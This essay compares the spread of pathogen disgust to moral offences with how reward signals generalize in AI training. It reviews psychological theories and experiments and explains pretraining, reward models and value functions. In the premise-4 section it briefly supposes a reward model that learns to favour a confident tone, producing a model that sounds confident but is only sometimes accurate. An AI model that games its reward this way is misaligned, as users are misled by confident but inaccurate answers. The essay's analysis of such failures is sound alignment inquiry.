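# Moral disgust as an analogy for how training signals generalize in AI systems

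## Pathogen disgust, moral disgust and the argument about training signals

Pathogen disgust is aversion to cues of infection, such as feces, rot and open sores. Most people feel it at spoiled meat, which can make them ill, so the aversion has an obvious use. Moral disgust is the disgust that people report or show at wrongdoing, including wrongdoing that carries no risk of infection. Many people report it at a betrayal, such as a friend selling a secret.

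Some writers on AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, compare pathogen disgust and moral disgust to machine learning. Developers train AI systems with numerical signals that mark outputs as better or worse. These writers reason that if a signal as old and specific as disgust could become attached to betrayal, a training signal might also become attached to things its developers never had in mind. The strength of this inference depends on how disgust came to cover wrongdoing, and on whether anything in AI training works the same way.

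### Disgust as a defence against infection

*Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* (Curtis, de Barra and Aunger, 2011) describes disgust as an evolved system that protects animals from infection by making its likely sources repellent. Its triggers seem very similar across cultures: bodily wastes, spoiled or unfamiliar food, sick and dead people, dirty places, certain animals, and objects that have touched any of these. The reaction includes a recognizable facial expression, withdrawal, nausea and a drop in blood pressure.

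Disgust belongs to what researchers call the behavioral immune system, the set of responses that reduce contact with infection. Schaller put the idea forward in 2006, as *The Inclusive Behavioral Immune System* recounts. It has a detecting part, which picks up possible sources of pathogens, and a responding part, the feelings and thoughts that then move the individual away from them. The ordinary immune system fights microbes that have already got in, and this takes a lot of energy, so it pays to avoid them beforehand. Behaviour of this kind is much older than people. Case and Stevenson (2024), in *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals*, mention a roundworm with 302 neurons that steers clear of certain harmful bacteria, and spiny lobsters that avoid other lobsters carrying a contagious virus. (Whether a lobster feels anything like disgust is a separate question.)

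People can't see microbes, so pathogen disgust relies on cues such as smell and appearance, and it makes mistakes. *Pathogens and Immigrants* explains that selection favours false alarms because missing a real infection is usually more harmful than avoiding something harmless. Suppose an infection is 100 times as harmful as wasting a safe meal. If *p* is the chance that the meal is infectious, avoiding it is better when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. A person who follows this rule will throw away a lot of good food but still be better off. Pathogen disgust therefore responds to many things that carry no pathogen, even when morality isn't involved.

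Surveys give mixed evidence on whether disgust follows actual infection. In *The evolution of disgust for pathogen detection and avoidance*, Hlay, Albert and colleagues (2021) asked 361 people, most of them in India and the United States, how disgusting they find things like "stepping on dog poop" (an item for pathogen disgust) and "stealing from a neighbor" (an item for moral disgust). People who lived where infectious disease kills more of the population scored higher on pathogen disgust, with a standardized coefficient of 0.35. But in a second study of 821 people, run in April 2020, pathogen disgust was lower in states with more recorded cases of COVID-19. The things that provoke disgust are better evidence that it evolved against infection. Curtis and colleagues argue that all the basic ones are related to the transmission of disease, though they set moral disgust aside before reaching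 that conclusion.

### Co-option and exaptation

Co-option is the use of an existing trait or mechanism for something other than what it evolved to do. Biologists had long known of such cases but had no settled word for the traits, so Gould and Vrba (1982) supplied one in *Exaptation*. They kept "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection built for its present role, and used "exaptation" for a feature that raises fitness now but that selection built for some other role or did not build at all.

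Gould and Vrba take one of their cases from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have unfused skulls too, so the gaps cannot have evolved to help with birth. Gould and Vrba also describe, without endorsing it, a common story in which feathers evolved for warmth, then helped an ancestor of birds catch insects, then made flight possible.

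A trait counts as an exaptation only if its new use is beneficial, so a trait that is merely triggered in the wrong situation does not qualify. Selection can act again after a trait is co-opted. For example, the black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water, and the shade helps it see fish. The wings evolved for flight, but Gould and Vrba consider the posture an adaptation for fishing.

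Psychologists disagree about how disgust came to apply to moral offences, and Case and Stevenson set out the main positions. Rozin and coworkers trace disgust to the rejection of bitter food and hold that human culture then extended it to moral offences. *Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* repeats their phrase for the change, from "the guardian of the mouth" to "the guardian of the soul". Tybur and coworkers hold that moral disgust has its own function, which is to communicate condemnation of people who steal or deceive. On their view, selection helped fit disgust to its moral use.

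### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training changes the weights, usually in several stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. For each prediction, the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After a very large number of these steps, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including text its developers don't want it to produce.

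Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand examples of helpful replies. It often uses the same calculations as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes an answer, and a person or a program scores it. Training then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The score is the reward signal: the number that a training process gives a system for its output, which determines what the process reinforces. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with a known solution. No such program exists for tact, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from human or AI judgments and then supplies the reward for new outputs. Typically the judges compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score *r*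 for each answer such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a judge should be equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by 2, a judge should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model grades answers that no person has read.

Reward often comes late. A program that learns chess may get its only reward at the end of the game, and in the meantime it needs some idea of how well it is doing. A value function provides this. It is a learned estimate of the future reward that a situation or plan will bring:

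$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$$

Here *s* is the situation, the *r*'s are the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner compares its estimate with what happened. The difference, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where *s′* is the new situation, determines how much the learner corrects the estimate. Some, but not all, methods for training language models keep a value function. Brains seem to compute something similar. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons encode reward prediction errors of this kind. That finding is a large part of why people compare emotions with reward signals.

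A language model deployed with fixed weights no longer receives reward for its answers, though it keeps the habits it learned from reward during training. A person, by contrast, continues to feel disgust and learn from it throughout life.

### The argument in four premises

1. Natural selection built disgust to respond to cues of infection.
2. The same signal now drives condemnation of acts that carry no infection.
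3. It came to do so through processes that do not check whether a new target serves the original function. (A target is the feature of the world, or of an output, to which a signal or a learned response attaches.)
4. AI training shares the relevant features of those processes.

The conclusion is that developers should expect training signals to attach to targets that nobody intended, to spread, and to persist.

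The first premise, that disgust began as a defence against infection, is fairly well supported, and the argument would still hold if it were partly wrong. If Rozin is right that disgust began with bitter tastes, then it was first a response to poison, and it has generalized at least as far in extending to moral violations.

Premise 2 claims both that moral disgust is the same signal and that it drives condemnation. There is some evidence for the second claim. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* reports that people who felt more disgust at a norm violation were more inclined to gossip about it, whereas anger was associated with stronger punishment of every kind. These are correlations between self-reports, so they cannot settle whether what participants called disgust was the feeling that rot produces. That question is disputed. Much current theory in moral psychology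 gives disgust a real part in moral judgment, but *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* raises the possibility that people who call an immoral act disgusting are only using a metaphor, as when they say it stinks.

The clearest example for premise 3 does not involve morality. Animals that fall ill after eating a food come to find it repellent, a form of learning known as the Garcia effect. Curtis and colleagues note that this learning can misfire in chemotherapy patients, who can acquire a long-lasting aversion to whatever they ate before the treatment made them nauseated. The mechanism links nausea to a recent meal without testing whether the meal caused it. The aversion is not an exaptation by Gould and Vrba's definition, because it does not benefit the patient, but the argument requires only that signals move to new targets without a check. However, this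 example shows only a small shift, from harmful food to harmless food, and does not explain how disgust could extend from food to betrayal.

Natural selection fits the premise less well, because new uses of a trait tend to disappear if they reduce reproduction. But selection doesn't depend on whether a new use still has anything to do with infection. If revulsion at cheats helped people's ancestors leave descendants, selection would have kept it.

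The case for premise 4 is that reinforcement learning, too, strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why it scored well. Suppose judges want accurate answers but also favor a confident tone. The reward model learns from their choices, and if confidence and accuracy usually occur together in the examples, nothing in the formula above separates the two. The trained model may then be confident but only sometimes accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and to what extent.

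None of the four premises is about how long an attachment lasts, so the word "persist" in the conclusion needs separate support. Curtis and colleagues provide some for disgust. They describe how the sight of lumpy milk becomes disgusting once a person has tasted it, and they report that such associations form quickly and fade slowly. We can't conclude anything about networks from this without evidence that trained responses also fade slowly.

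### Two readings of the comparison

"Disgust is like a training signal" can mean two things, and writers do not always say which they mean. On one reading, natural selection corresponds to the whole training process, and disgust is one of its products. On the other, disgust corresponds to the reward signal, and the products are what a person learns from it in one lifetime.

| | Natural selection and the whole of training | Innate signal and reward signal |
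|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping in people | Natural selection, over many generations | Disgust, within one lifetime |
| What does the shaping in AI | Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together | The reward signal during reinforcement learning |
| Product in people | An inherited trait, such as disgust | A learned aversion, such as to the sight of lumpy milk |
| Product in AI | A disposition of the trained model | A disposition of the trained model |

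The second reading relies on the idea of an innate signal, a response built by the genome that drives learning by marking a situation as good or bad. An essay in the magazine Asterisk develops this idea from the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is largely fixed at birth and sends the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. The essay compares these signals to the cost and reward functions of present-day AI but calls them far more varied. In AI research the engineer provides the reward function, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. On the second reading, natural selection has the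 engineer's role, in that it shapes the signals but takes no part in the learning itself.

The analogy is loose in places. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, conventional reinforcement learning treats reward as a fixed function of the environment, whereas the brain splits it among many drives and changes it over a lifetime. Disgust is a good example. Curtis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had gone 15 hours without food showed weaker facial expressions of disgust at repellent food, but reacted to bodily wastes as strongly as ever. The Asterisk essay also concedes that developers do not train large language models the way Byrnes describes, and that his account may have little bearing on AI safety if such models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

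Which reading moral disgust fits depends on how it arose. If Tybur is right that it evolved for its own purpose, it fits the first reading and is weak evidence about how a learner extends a signal it already has. If Rozin is right that disgust was extended to morality largely through culture, after the biology was in place, it fits the second reading better, although a culture is not a single learner. The aversions of chemotherapy patients fit the second reading whoever is right. One reading can therefore be wrong while the other is right, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

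### Hesse's test of an analogy

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out when an analogy can support a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) presents her scheme as a table with one column for each of the two things compared. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the columns. Vertical relations hold within a column, between the known features and the further feature that the argument carries over to the other column. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the other column. Resemblances that have nothing to do with the effect don't support the prediction, however many there are.

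A deliberately silly example in the same article shows why. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

Disgust and reward have clear horizontal relations, since both mark things as good or bad and both drive learning. What the analogy predicts depends on why disgust spread. If it spread because learners credit whatever came shortly before the signal, as in the chemotherapy case, then the analogy gives some reason to expect the same result from reinforcement learning, which also assigns credit this way. If disgust reached betrayal because people who live in groups gain from condemning cheats together, the analogy predicts nothing about a network that learns from a reward model, because the network gains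 nothing from condemnation. Both causes may have operated, in which case part of the analogy holds.

Hesse's condition is probably too strict as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that lightning would also be drawn to metal points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but the guess was still reasonable. However, Franklin took his list as a reason to test the guess, and he asked for the experiment to be done. Nobody can rerun the evolution of disgust to find out which cause was responsible, but researchers can train the same network twice with different rewards and compare what it learns.

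## Whether moral condemnation really uses the pathogen signal

The argument about training signals depends on moral disgust being the same signal that people feel at rot. People use the same word for both from an early age. Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust*, cite an experiment in which children as young as six called unfair and harmful acts "disgusting" and matched them to pictures of disgusted faces. But the word may be only a metaphor, so we can't tell from it what they feel.

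Psychologists have three main accounts of moral disgust. All three are compatible with premise 1, which even Landy and Piazza, who are sceptical about moral disgust, broadly accept in *Re-Evaluating Moral Disgust*. The accounts differ on premise 2 and on how much the old defence against infection is involved when somebody condemns a thief.

### Rozin and Haidt: disgust itself spread to wrongdoing

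The model of Rozin, Haidt and McCauley dominated research on disgust for about two decades. It traces disgust to the rejection of bitter food, which newborn babies and rats show by gaping. According to the model, this response grew into "core disgust", an aversion to certain foods, animals and bodily products that protects against infection. People then came to feel disgust at corpses, wounds and sex, because these remind them that they are animals and will die. They also came to feel it at contact with strangers and undesirable people, and at moral offences, where its function is to protect the social order. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe moral disgust on this theory as a response that expanded to serve functions it did not evolve for, which is close to Gould and Vrba's concept of exaptation.

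Haidt also argued that disgust causes moral judgment. A person who hears about incest feels a quick flash of revulsion and judges the act wrong because of it, and any arguments come afterwards. He and others later proposed that people have an innate moral mechanism for purity, which first kept them away from poisons and corpses and now also responds to offences against God or the natural order. Premise 2 depends on this account, in which disgust has spread to new targets and causes people to condemn them.

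Tybur and colleagues object mainly to the part of the model about animal nature. Many species avoid corpses, presumably without worrying about their souls. Breathing and sleeping are as animal as urinating, yet nobody finds them disgusting. According to the model, urinating reminds people of their animal nature and breathing does not, but the only evidence for the reminder is the disgust it was supposed to explain. The moral part of the model has a similar problem. Americans are said to feel moral disgust at "sleazy" acts, but the model doesn't explain what makes an act sleazy. These are good objections to the model's explanations, but they don't show that disgust failed to spread.

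### Tybur: disgust informs a separate system

Tybur and colleagues think researchers have run two questions together: why people condemn disgusting acts, and why they call wrong acts disgusting.

Their explanation of why people condemn disgusting acts begins with punishment. People live in groups that punish those who break moral rules, so everyone has an interest in which rules the group adopts. A rule against adultery, for example, benefits someone in a committed relationship but hurts someone who wants many partners. The consequences of most proposed rules are hard to foresee, but disgust offers a rough guide, because a person revolted by an act would probably never do it and so gives up very little if the group forbids it. If a village considers a ban on eating insects, a villager who finds insects revolting gives up nothing by supporting it, while one who likes fried crickets would lose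 a food they enjoy.

On this account, disgust remains a signal about infection (or about unsuitable sexual partners), and a separate system uses it as one input in determining which rules a person supports. Other inputs include how many people agree, how much status they have, and whether anyone could enforce the rule. The system must also treat the act as a candidate for a moral rule, which explains why people can find many things disgusting without thinking them wrong. Tybur and colleagues cite research on incest in support. The childhood cues of kinship that predict a person's own sexual aversion to a sibling also predict how strongly that person opposes incest between other people.

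To explain why people call theft disgusting, Tybur and colleagues point to the position of bystanders. Bystanders who split evenly between the two sides of a dispute can make the fight longer and more damaging. They suffer less if nearly everyone condemns the same person, so they gain from showing early whom they condemn. The disgust face suits this purpose because people everywhere recognize it quickly and already take it as a sign of opposition. A bystander can make the face at a theft even though nothing about the theft is infectious.

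If Tybur and colleagues are right, the expression of disgust should carry over to moral offences without the urge to keep away. Some evidence supports this, since reports of moral disgust correlate with reports of anger, which makes people approach an offender, and with a wish to lash out. Hutcherson and Gross, by contrast, think moral disgust marks dangerous people so that others can avoid them. Tybur and colleagues answer that people also call an executive disgusting for refusing to sit next to a laborer on a train, though he poses little danger. They admit that their ideas about morality are more exploratory than those about infection.

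### Piazza: most moral "disgust" is anger or disapproval

Piazza, Landy and colleagues argue in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition* that "disgust" has two meanings, and that questionnaires don't separate them. In 2002, Nabi used different words to prompt people's memories, and found that "disgust" brought back much the same things as "anger", such as cheating and lying, while "grossed out" brought back blood, vomit and dead bodies. Royzman and coworkers asked about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite instead of using the word "disgust", and people did not report these symptoms in response to moral violations that involved nothing infectious.

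Piazza and colleagues also look at what makes disgust stronger or weaker. Young and Saxe described to participants two relatives who had sex, either knowing or not knowing that they were related. Participants judged the act more wrong if the couple knew, but about equally disgusting either way. Russell and Giner-Sorolla had people read about acts such as kicking a dog or eating a dead dog, and then list up to five things that would change their opinion. Making the list reduced their anger but not their disgust. Moral judgment depends heavily on intentions and excuses, so if disgust responds to neither, it is unlikely to be what drives moral judgment.

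Some evidence supports the other side. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman found that people used slightly more disgust words, relative to anger words, for a man who beat his girlfriend's cat than for one who beat his girlfriend. They also thought the cat beater had the worse character. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman conclude that moral disgust is a response to bad character. Piazza and colleagues reply that these participants may only have been expressing disapproval. That is possible, but it makes their view hard to refute with questionnaires. They say that nausea and an urge to vomit at ordinary cheating or stealing, measured in several ways at once, would count against their view. The closest evidence they know of is a study by Chan and coworkers, in which people consumed less after thinking about violations such as incest and theft.

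Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue against a purity mechanism in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*. They reviewed how psychologists defined and measured purity between 1990 and 2019 and found about nine understandings of it, ranging from respect for God to not eating gross things. The common feature was the absence of obvious harm to another person. Gray and colleagues conclude that such a mixed category can't be a distinct basis for moral judgment or have any special tie to disgust. They have their own theory to defend, in which people condemn impure acts because they perceive harm in them, but independent evidence supports part of it. When Royzman and coworkers asked people about spitting at the dinner table, their belief that someone had been negatively affected predicted whether they thought it morally wrong much better than how grossed out they felt.

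### Experiments that induce disgust

If disgust drives condemnation, then people might condemn an act more harshly when something unrelated to it also disgusts them. Psychologists have tested this by inducing such "incidental disgust" with foul smells, unpleasant film clips and nasty drinks.

In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive that their participants found disgusting. The participants then rated how wrong six acts were, including a politician taking bribes and a man cooking and eating his dead dog. People who drank the bitters gave much harsher ratings. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here *d* was 1.09 against water and 1.22 against punch. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* can be turned into the chance that a random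 person from one group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d* of 1.09 gives 78%, and no difference at all would give 50%.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of incidental disgust and found an average *d* of 0.11, which means a randomly chosen disgusted participant has about a 53% chance of judging more harshly than a randomly chosen control participant. Even that may be too high, because null results are less likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin estimated the missing results from the asymmetry in the available ones, *d* fell to −0.01. Many of the experiments were also confounded, because participants may resent an experimenter who exposes them to something foul, and that resentment could make their judgments harsher.

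Before the correction, the effect was largest for tastes and smells, which made the bitter-drink experiment a sensible one to repeat. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reports a replication with 1,137 people in 11 studies, at five universities in the United States and three in Europe. The studies used the same six stories and checked that the bitters disgusted people. The combined estimates were all smaller than the original ones, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The original experiment had found its clearest effect among political conservatives, but the replication found no reliable effect among its 142 conservatives. One analysis showed harsher judgments after bitters than after water, but no such difference between bitters and punch. Overall, the data favored the hypothesis of no effect.

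This result is a particular problem for Rozin and Haidt, who say disgust began with bitter tastes. It also somewhat weakens the case made by Tybur and colleagues, who had cited the bitter-drink experiment, among others, as consistent with their view that disgust feeds into moral judgment. But their theory is mainly about disgust at the act itself, and a nasty drink carries no information about what a person would lose if a group banned shoplifting. Piazza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to isolate the emotion an act arouses and show that it comes before the judgment. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that disgust generally amplifies condemnation, but they leave open whether revulsion at incest contributes to the judgment that incest is wrong.

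Where induced emotion does have an effect, disgust doesn't seem to be special. Cheng and coworkers found that fear, grief and excitement made moral judgments harsher than a neutral state did, by about as much as disgust did. Fast music also made them harsher than slow music did. *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* reports an experiment in which people refused 36% of offers to share money after a disgusting prompt and 33% after a neutral one. After a sad prompt they refused 35%, which was not reliably different from either.

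Studies of temperament give premise 2 only weak support. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge moral offences, which means the two share about 5% of their variation. Piazza and colleagues cite work by Landy and Piazza in which easily disgusted people also judged paintings and other people's intelligence more harshly. Anxiety and anger predicted harsher moral judgments as well. A general tendency to react strongly would explain all of these findings without any particular role for disgust.

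### Faces and brain activity

People's faces might reveal feelings that their words do not. In 2009, Chapman and colleagues used electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, to study people playing the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Unfair offers activated the levator labii, the muscle that raises the upper lip and helps wrinkle the nose at something foul. This response also predicted which offers people refused. In 2011, Cannon and coworkers found more activity in the same muscle when people read about someone cheating at cards.

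Piazza and colleagues doubt that a raised lip is good evidence of disgust, because other emotions can move the same muscle and people can wrinkle their noses on purpose to show disapproval. Widen and coworkers proposed that bodily disgust has a different expression, a "sick face" with a dropped jaw, like that of someone about to vomit. Yoder and coworkers asked observers which face a person would make in response to different things. The observers tended to choose the sick face for dirty toilets and spoiled milk, and the wrinkled nose for bullying and stealing. Hardly anyone chose the sick face for the moral offences.

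Tybur's account predicts this pattern, because in it people use the expression of disgust without feeling nausea. We can't tell from Chapman's result whether the players felt disgust or only displayed it. An experiment could compare players who think somebody is watching with players who think they are alone, because Tybur and colleagues expect the display to depend on having an audience.

Brain imaging gives Rozin and Haidt their best recent support. In *Rotten to the core*, Gan and colleagues summarize their 2024 study. They scanned 78 people who were rating their disgust at pictures from 1 to 5, and used machine learning to find a pattern of activity across the whole brain that predicted the ratings. The pattern also worked in a second group of 30 people. It tracked responses to disgusting pictures in two further groups, to a nasty taste in a group of 30, and to unfair offers in the Ultimatum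 Game in a group of 43. No single brain region predicted disgust as well as the whole pattern.

This is harder to dismiss as a metaphor than a questionnaire answer, but the pattern could partly reflect unpleasantness in general. Gan and colleagues compared theirs with existing patterns for fear and for negative feeling, and each predicted its own emotion best, although they overlapped. For responses to unfair offers, anger is a more obvious alternative explanation. *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, examines this using imaging data from 3,266 participants. Unfairness activated parts of the insula (a fold of cortex involved in bodily feelings) that anger and disgust also activate. Its overlap with disgust also included two frontal regions. The brain data therefore slightly favour disgust but don't rule out anger. They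 also concern people who receive a bad offer themselves, which is quite different from condemning a stranger's betrayal of a friend.

How closely a response resembles physical disgust seems to depend more on the type of offence than on whether it is moral. Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti (2025), in *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors*, reviewed 44 studies published by August 2022. They suggest that responses to impure acts closely resemble physical disgust, while responses to other social and moral offences may be more like anger or fear. They cite an experiment by Simpson and coworkers in which disgust at physically repellent images faded over time while disgust at images of immoral acts grew, which would be surprising if the two were the same feeling. But they also cite a finding by Vicario and coworkers that hungry people condemn moral offences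 less. Hunger also weakens disgust at repellent food, so this hints at a shared process.

Premise 2 is therefore best supported for acts such as incest or eating a pet. But these acts involve sex, corpses and strange food, so disgust at them extends pathogen disgust only slightly. Betrayal and hypocrisy would be a much larger extension, and the evidence that people feel pathogen disgust at them is weak.

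### Genes, learning and culture

If disgust did spread to moral offenses, one possible route is genetic change, with natural selection favoring ancestors who felt some revulsion at cheats. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* gives two reasons why this could have happened. People who steal or lie may seem more likely to break the rules that protect against disease too, in which case disgust at a thief is still an indirect way to avoid infection. Alternatively, the function of disgust may have broadened to include avoiding people who are harmful in other ways.

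Landy and Goodwin describe a version of individual learning in which an act becomes disgusting because it brings something infectious to mind. Necrophilia, for example, need not make anyone ill, but it is hard to think about without thinking of corpses. Conditioning and beliefs about contagion can create other such links. What a person learns this way is lost when they die, unless someone else picks it up.

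Cultural transmission doesn't require the learner to feel anything first. Rottman, Young and Kelemen tried to make children see unfamiliar acts as wrong. Making the children feel disgusted had no effect, but telling them that the acts were disgusting worked, as did telling them that the acts made people angry. Piazza and colleagues take this to mean that people judge an act partly by whether they expect others to find it disgusting, whatever they feel themselves. Rules about food and the body also vary between cultures in ways that suggest they are taught. In Shweder's interviews, Brahmin Indians thought it wrong for a son to eat chicken shortly after his father's death, and people in Chicago did not.

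These routes can work together, and each probably plays a different part. Tybur and colleagues list moral rules from the past century about cloning, genetically engineered crops and cigarette smoke around children. Genes cannot have changed fast enough to produce a specific response to any of these. Natural selection may have made people ready to moralize disgusting things, but if cloning disgusts anyone, they must have acquired that disgust through learning or culture.

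The routes also filter new targets differently, which matters for premise 3. Natural selection removes reactions that reduce reproduction, but a culture keeps whatever reactions people keep repeating and enforcing, whether or not they protect anyone. Individual learning is the closest comparison to AI training, though a language model also learns a great deal of human culture from its training text.

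### What each account would imply for AI

If Rozin and Haidt are right, the nearest counterpart in AI is a reward model that extends its judges' ratings to kinds of output they never considered. Suppose judges mark down insults, and the reward model learns to mark down blunt criticism too, even when it is polite. The same learned response would then produce both low scores. If the developer retrained the reward model to tolerate insults, its scores for blunt criticism should also rise.

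On Tybur's account, the fault could lie in a system that uses the signal rather than in the signal itself. For example, a website might score every post for rudeness, and a second program might use that score, along with complaints and legal rules, to decide which posts to remove. If harmless posts begin to disappear, the score may be as accurate as before, and the problem could be in how the second program uses it. Retraining the scorer would then do little good, and the developer would have to examine every system that takes the score as an input. The analogy is limited, because on Tybur's account natural selection built the second system for a purpose of its own, and training a network won't necessarily produce such a system.

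If Piazza and colleagues are right, moral disgust gives little reason to expect training signals to spread, because people mostly extended the word "disgust" to betrayal rather than the response to pathogens. A language model trained on human writing will call both rotten meat and bribery disgusting because people do, whether or not it processes them in the same way. Similarly, developers can label both an insult and instructions for making a poison "harmful" even if a model detects the two by unrelated means. Training the model to stop insulting people might then have no effect on whether it explains how to make the poison.

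## How a signal attaches to an abstract target

According to Premise 3, disgust reached new targets through processes that operate whether or not a new target serves the original function. Disgust can attach easily to spoiled meat, because receptors in the nose detect the chemicals it gives off. Betrayal is a much harder target because it has no smell, and two betrayals, such as a whispered secret and a signature on a contract, may look and sound nothing alike. If people feel real disgust at betrayal, something must connect an old bodily response to an idea that each of them had to learn.

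### The access problem

Some researchers think that genes can't make this connection directly, because the cortex learns nearly everything it represents from experience. Byrnes holds this view, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) calls the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. On his account, a person's knowledge is a vast collection of unlabeled patterns linked to one another. The pattern that represents "my friend sold my secret" probably involves different neurons in different people. The genes were in place before that pattern formed, so they can't specify which neurons to connect to the disgust response.

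Nerve fibers from the eyes and nose, by contrast, reach the brain at predictable places, so genes can build simple detectors there. Byrnes gives the example of a brainstem circuit that reacts to a skittering spider. Such circuits respond to fairly crude patterns of shape and motion, so they also fire at centipedes and can miss a venomous spider that stays still.

The brains of people who are blind from birth develop a different layout, so their concept of a person probably isn't located where it would be in someone who can see. A fixed connection between the usual location and an emotion would therefore attach the emotion to the wrong thing. Yet blind people care about their friends, which suggests that feelings become attached to concepts in some other way.

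AI developers have a similar problem. A developer who wants a network to value honesty can't tell before training which weights will represent honesty, so they can't write a reward function that reads those weights. They have to reward something observable instead, such as an answer that a judge marks as honest.

Some evolutionary psychologists think the argument would also rule out the retina, which genes build without having to locate a finished one. Variants that built a slightly better retina left more descendants, and variants that made people slightly more revolted by cheats could have spread in the same way. Selection would not need access to the concept of betrayal, because it acts on the response's effects. These critics add that biologists have explained a great deal of animal behavior by asking what problem it solved, without first working out what genes can wire. They also point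 out that behavioral traits become more heritable as people grow up, which seems odd if genes supply only a few simple signals at birth and people learn the rest from experience.

Defenders of the access problem accept that selection produced complicated behavior, and ask what mechanism it could have used. Asking this doesn't deny that selection worked, just as pointing out that chemistry limits how a cell can work doesn't deny that cells work. They attribute the rise in heritability to people with different innate drives finding, over years, the friends, jobs and opinions that suit those drives. The comparison with the retina is also imperfect, because a retina develops in much the same way in everyone, whereas a person's idea of betrayal depends on what they have lived through.

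Imprinting suggests how both sides could be partly right. A newly hatched duckling follows a large moving object nearby, usually its mother, and soon recognizes her in particular. Genes supply a crude detector that is right often enough, and learning builds a much better concept on top of it. If disgust works like this, selection only needed to build a learner that could extend disgust beyond things the nose can detect, without having to find the concept of betrayal itself.

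### Conditioning, resemblance and contact

Conditioning is the simplest way for disgust to reach a new object. A neutral thing that regularly accompanies something repellent becomes repellent too, like the meals that chemotherapy patients come to hate. A standard model of conditioning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, describes the process in one line:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V)$$

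Here λ is the strength of the outcome, ΣV is the total prediction from all the cues present, and α is a learning rate. The strength of every cue present changes by the same amount, ΔV. The formula has no term for whether a cue caused the outcome, but a cue that stops predicting the outcome loses strength. Premise 3 is therefore right that the original function of disgust plays no role in this kind of learning, but it still matters whether a target predicts the signal.

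Betrayal rarely comes with a smell, so people probably don't learn to find it disgusting through direct pairing with rot. A more plausible pairing is with a parent's disgusted face, if a child sees it whenever the family talks about a cheat. But experiments by Rottman, Young and Kelemen suggested that telling children an act is disgusting may have more effect than making them feel disgusted.

In 1986 Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff tested two further routes, contact and resemblance. They took these from anthropologists' descriptions of sympathetic magic, in which things that have touched remain connected and things that look alike share properties. To test contact, they dipped a dead, sterilized cockroach into a glass of juice. Participants found the juice much less appealing afterward, even though the insect could not have infected them. To test resemblance, they offered two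 pieces of chocolate fudge, one shaped like dog feces. Participants preferred the other piece, though they knew both were the same fudge. They were also more reluctant to hold rubber imitation vomit between their lips than a rubber sink stopper.

These experiments support premise 3 because participants remained reluctant despite having good reason to think the objects were safe. But they don't show that disgust extends to betrayal. Fudge shaped like feces looks like feces, whereas a broken promise resembles feces only in what people say and think about it. In the result closest to a moral case, participants were less willing to wear a laundered shirt if somebody they disliked had worn it. Laundering removes most of the infection risk, so the shirt's history must have mattered for some other reason. But people may refuse a disliked person's shirt without feeling disgust.

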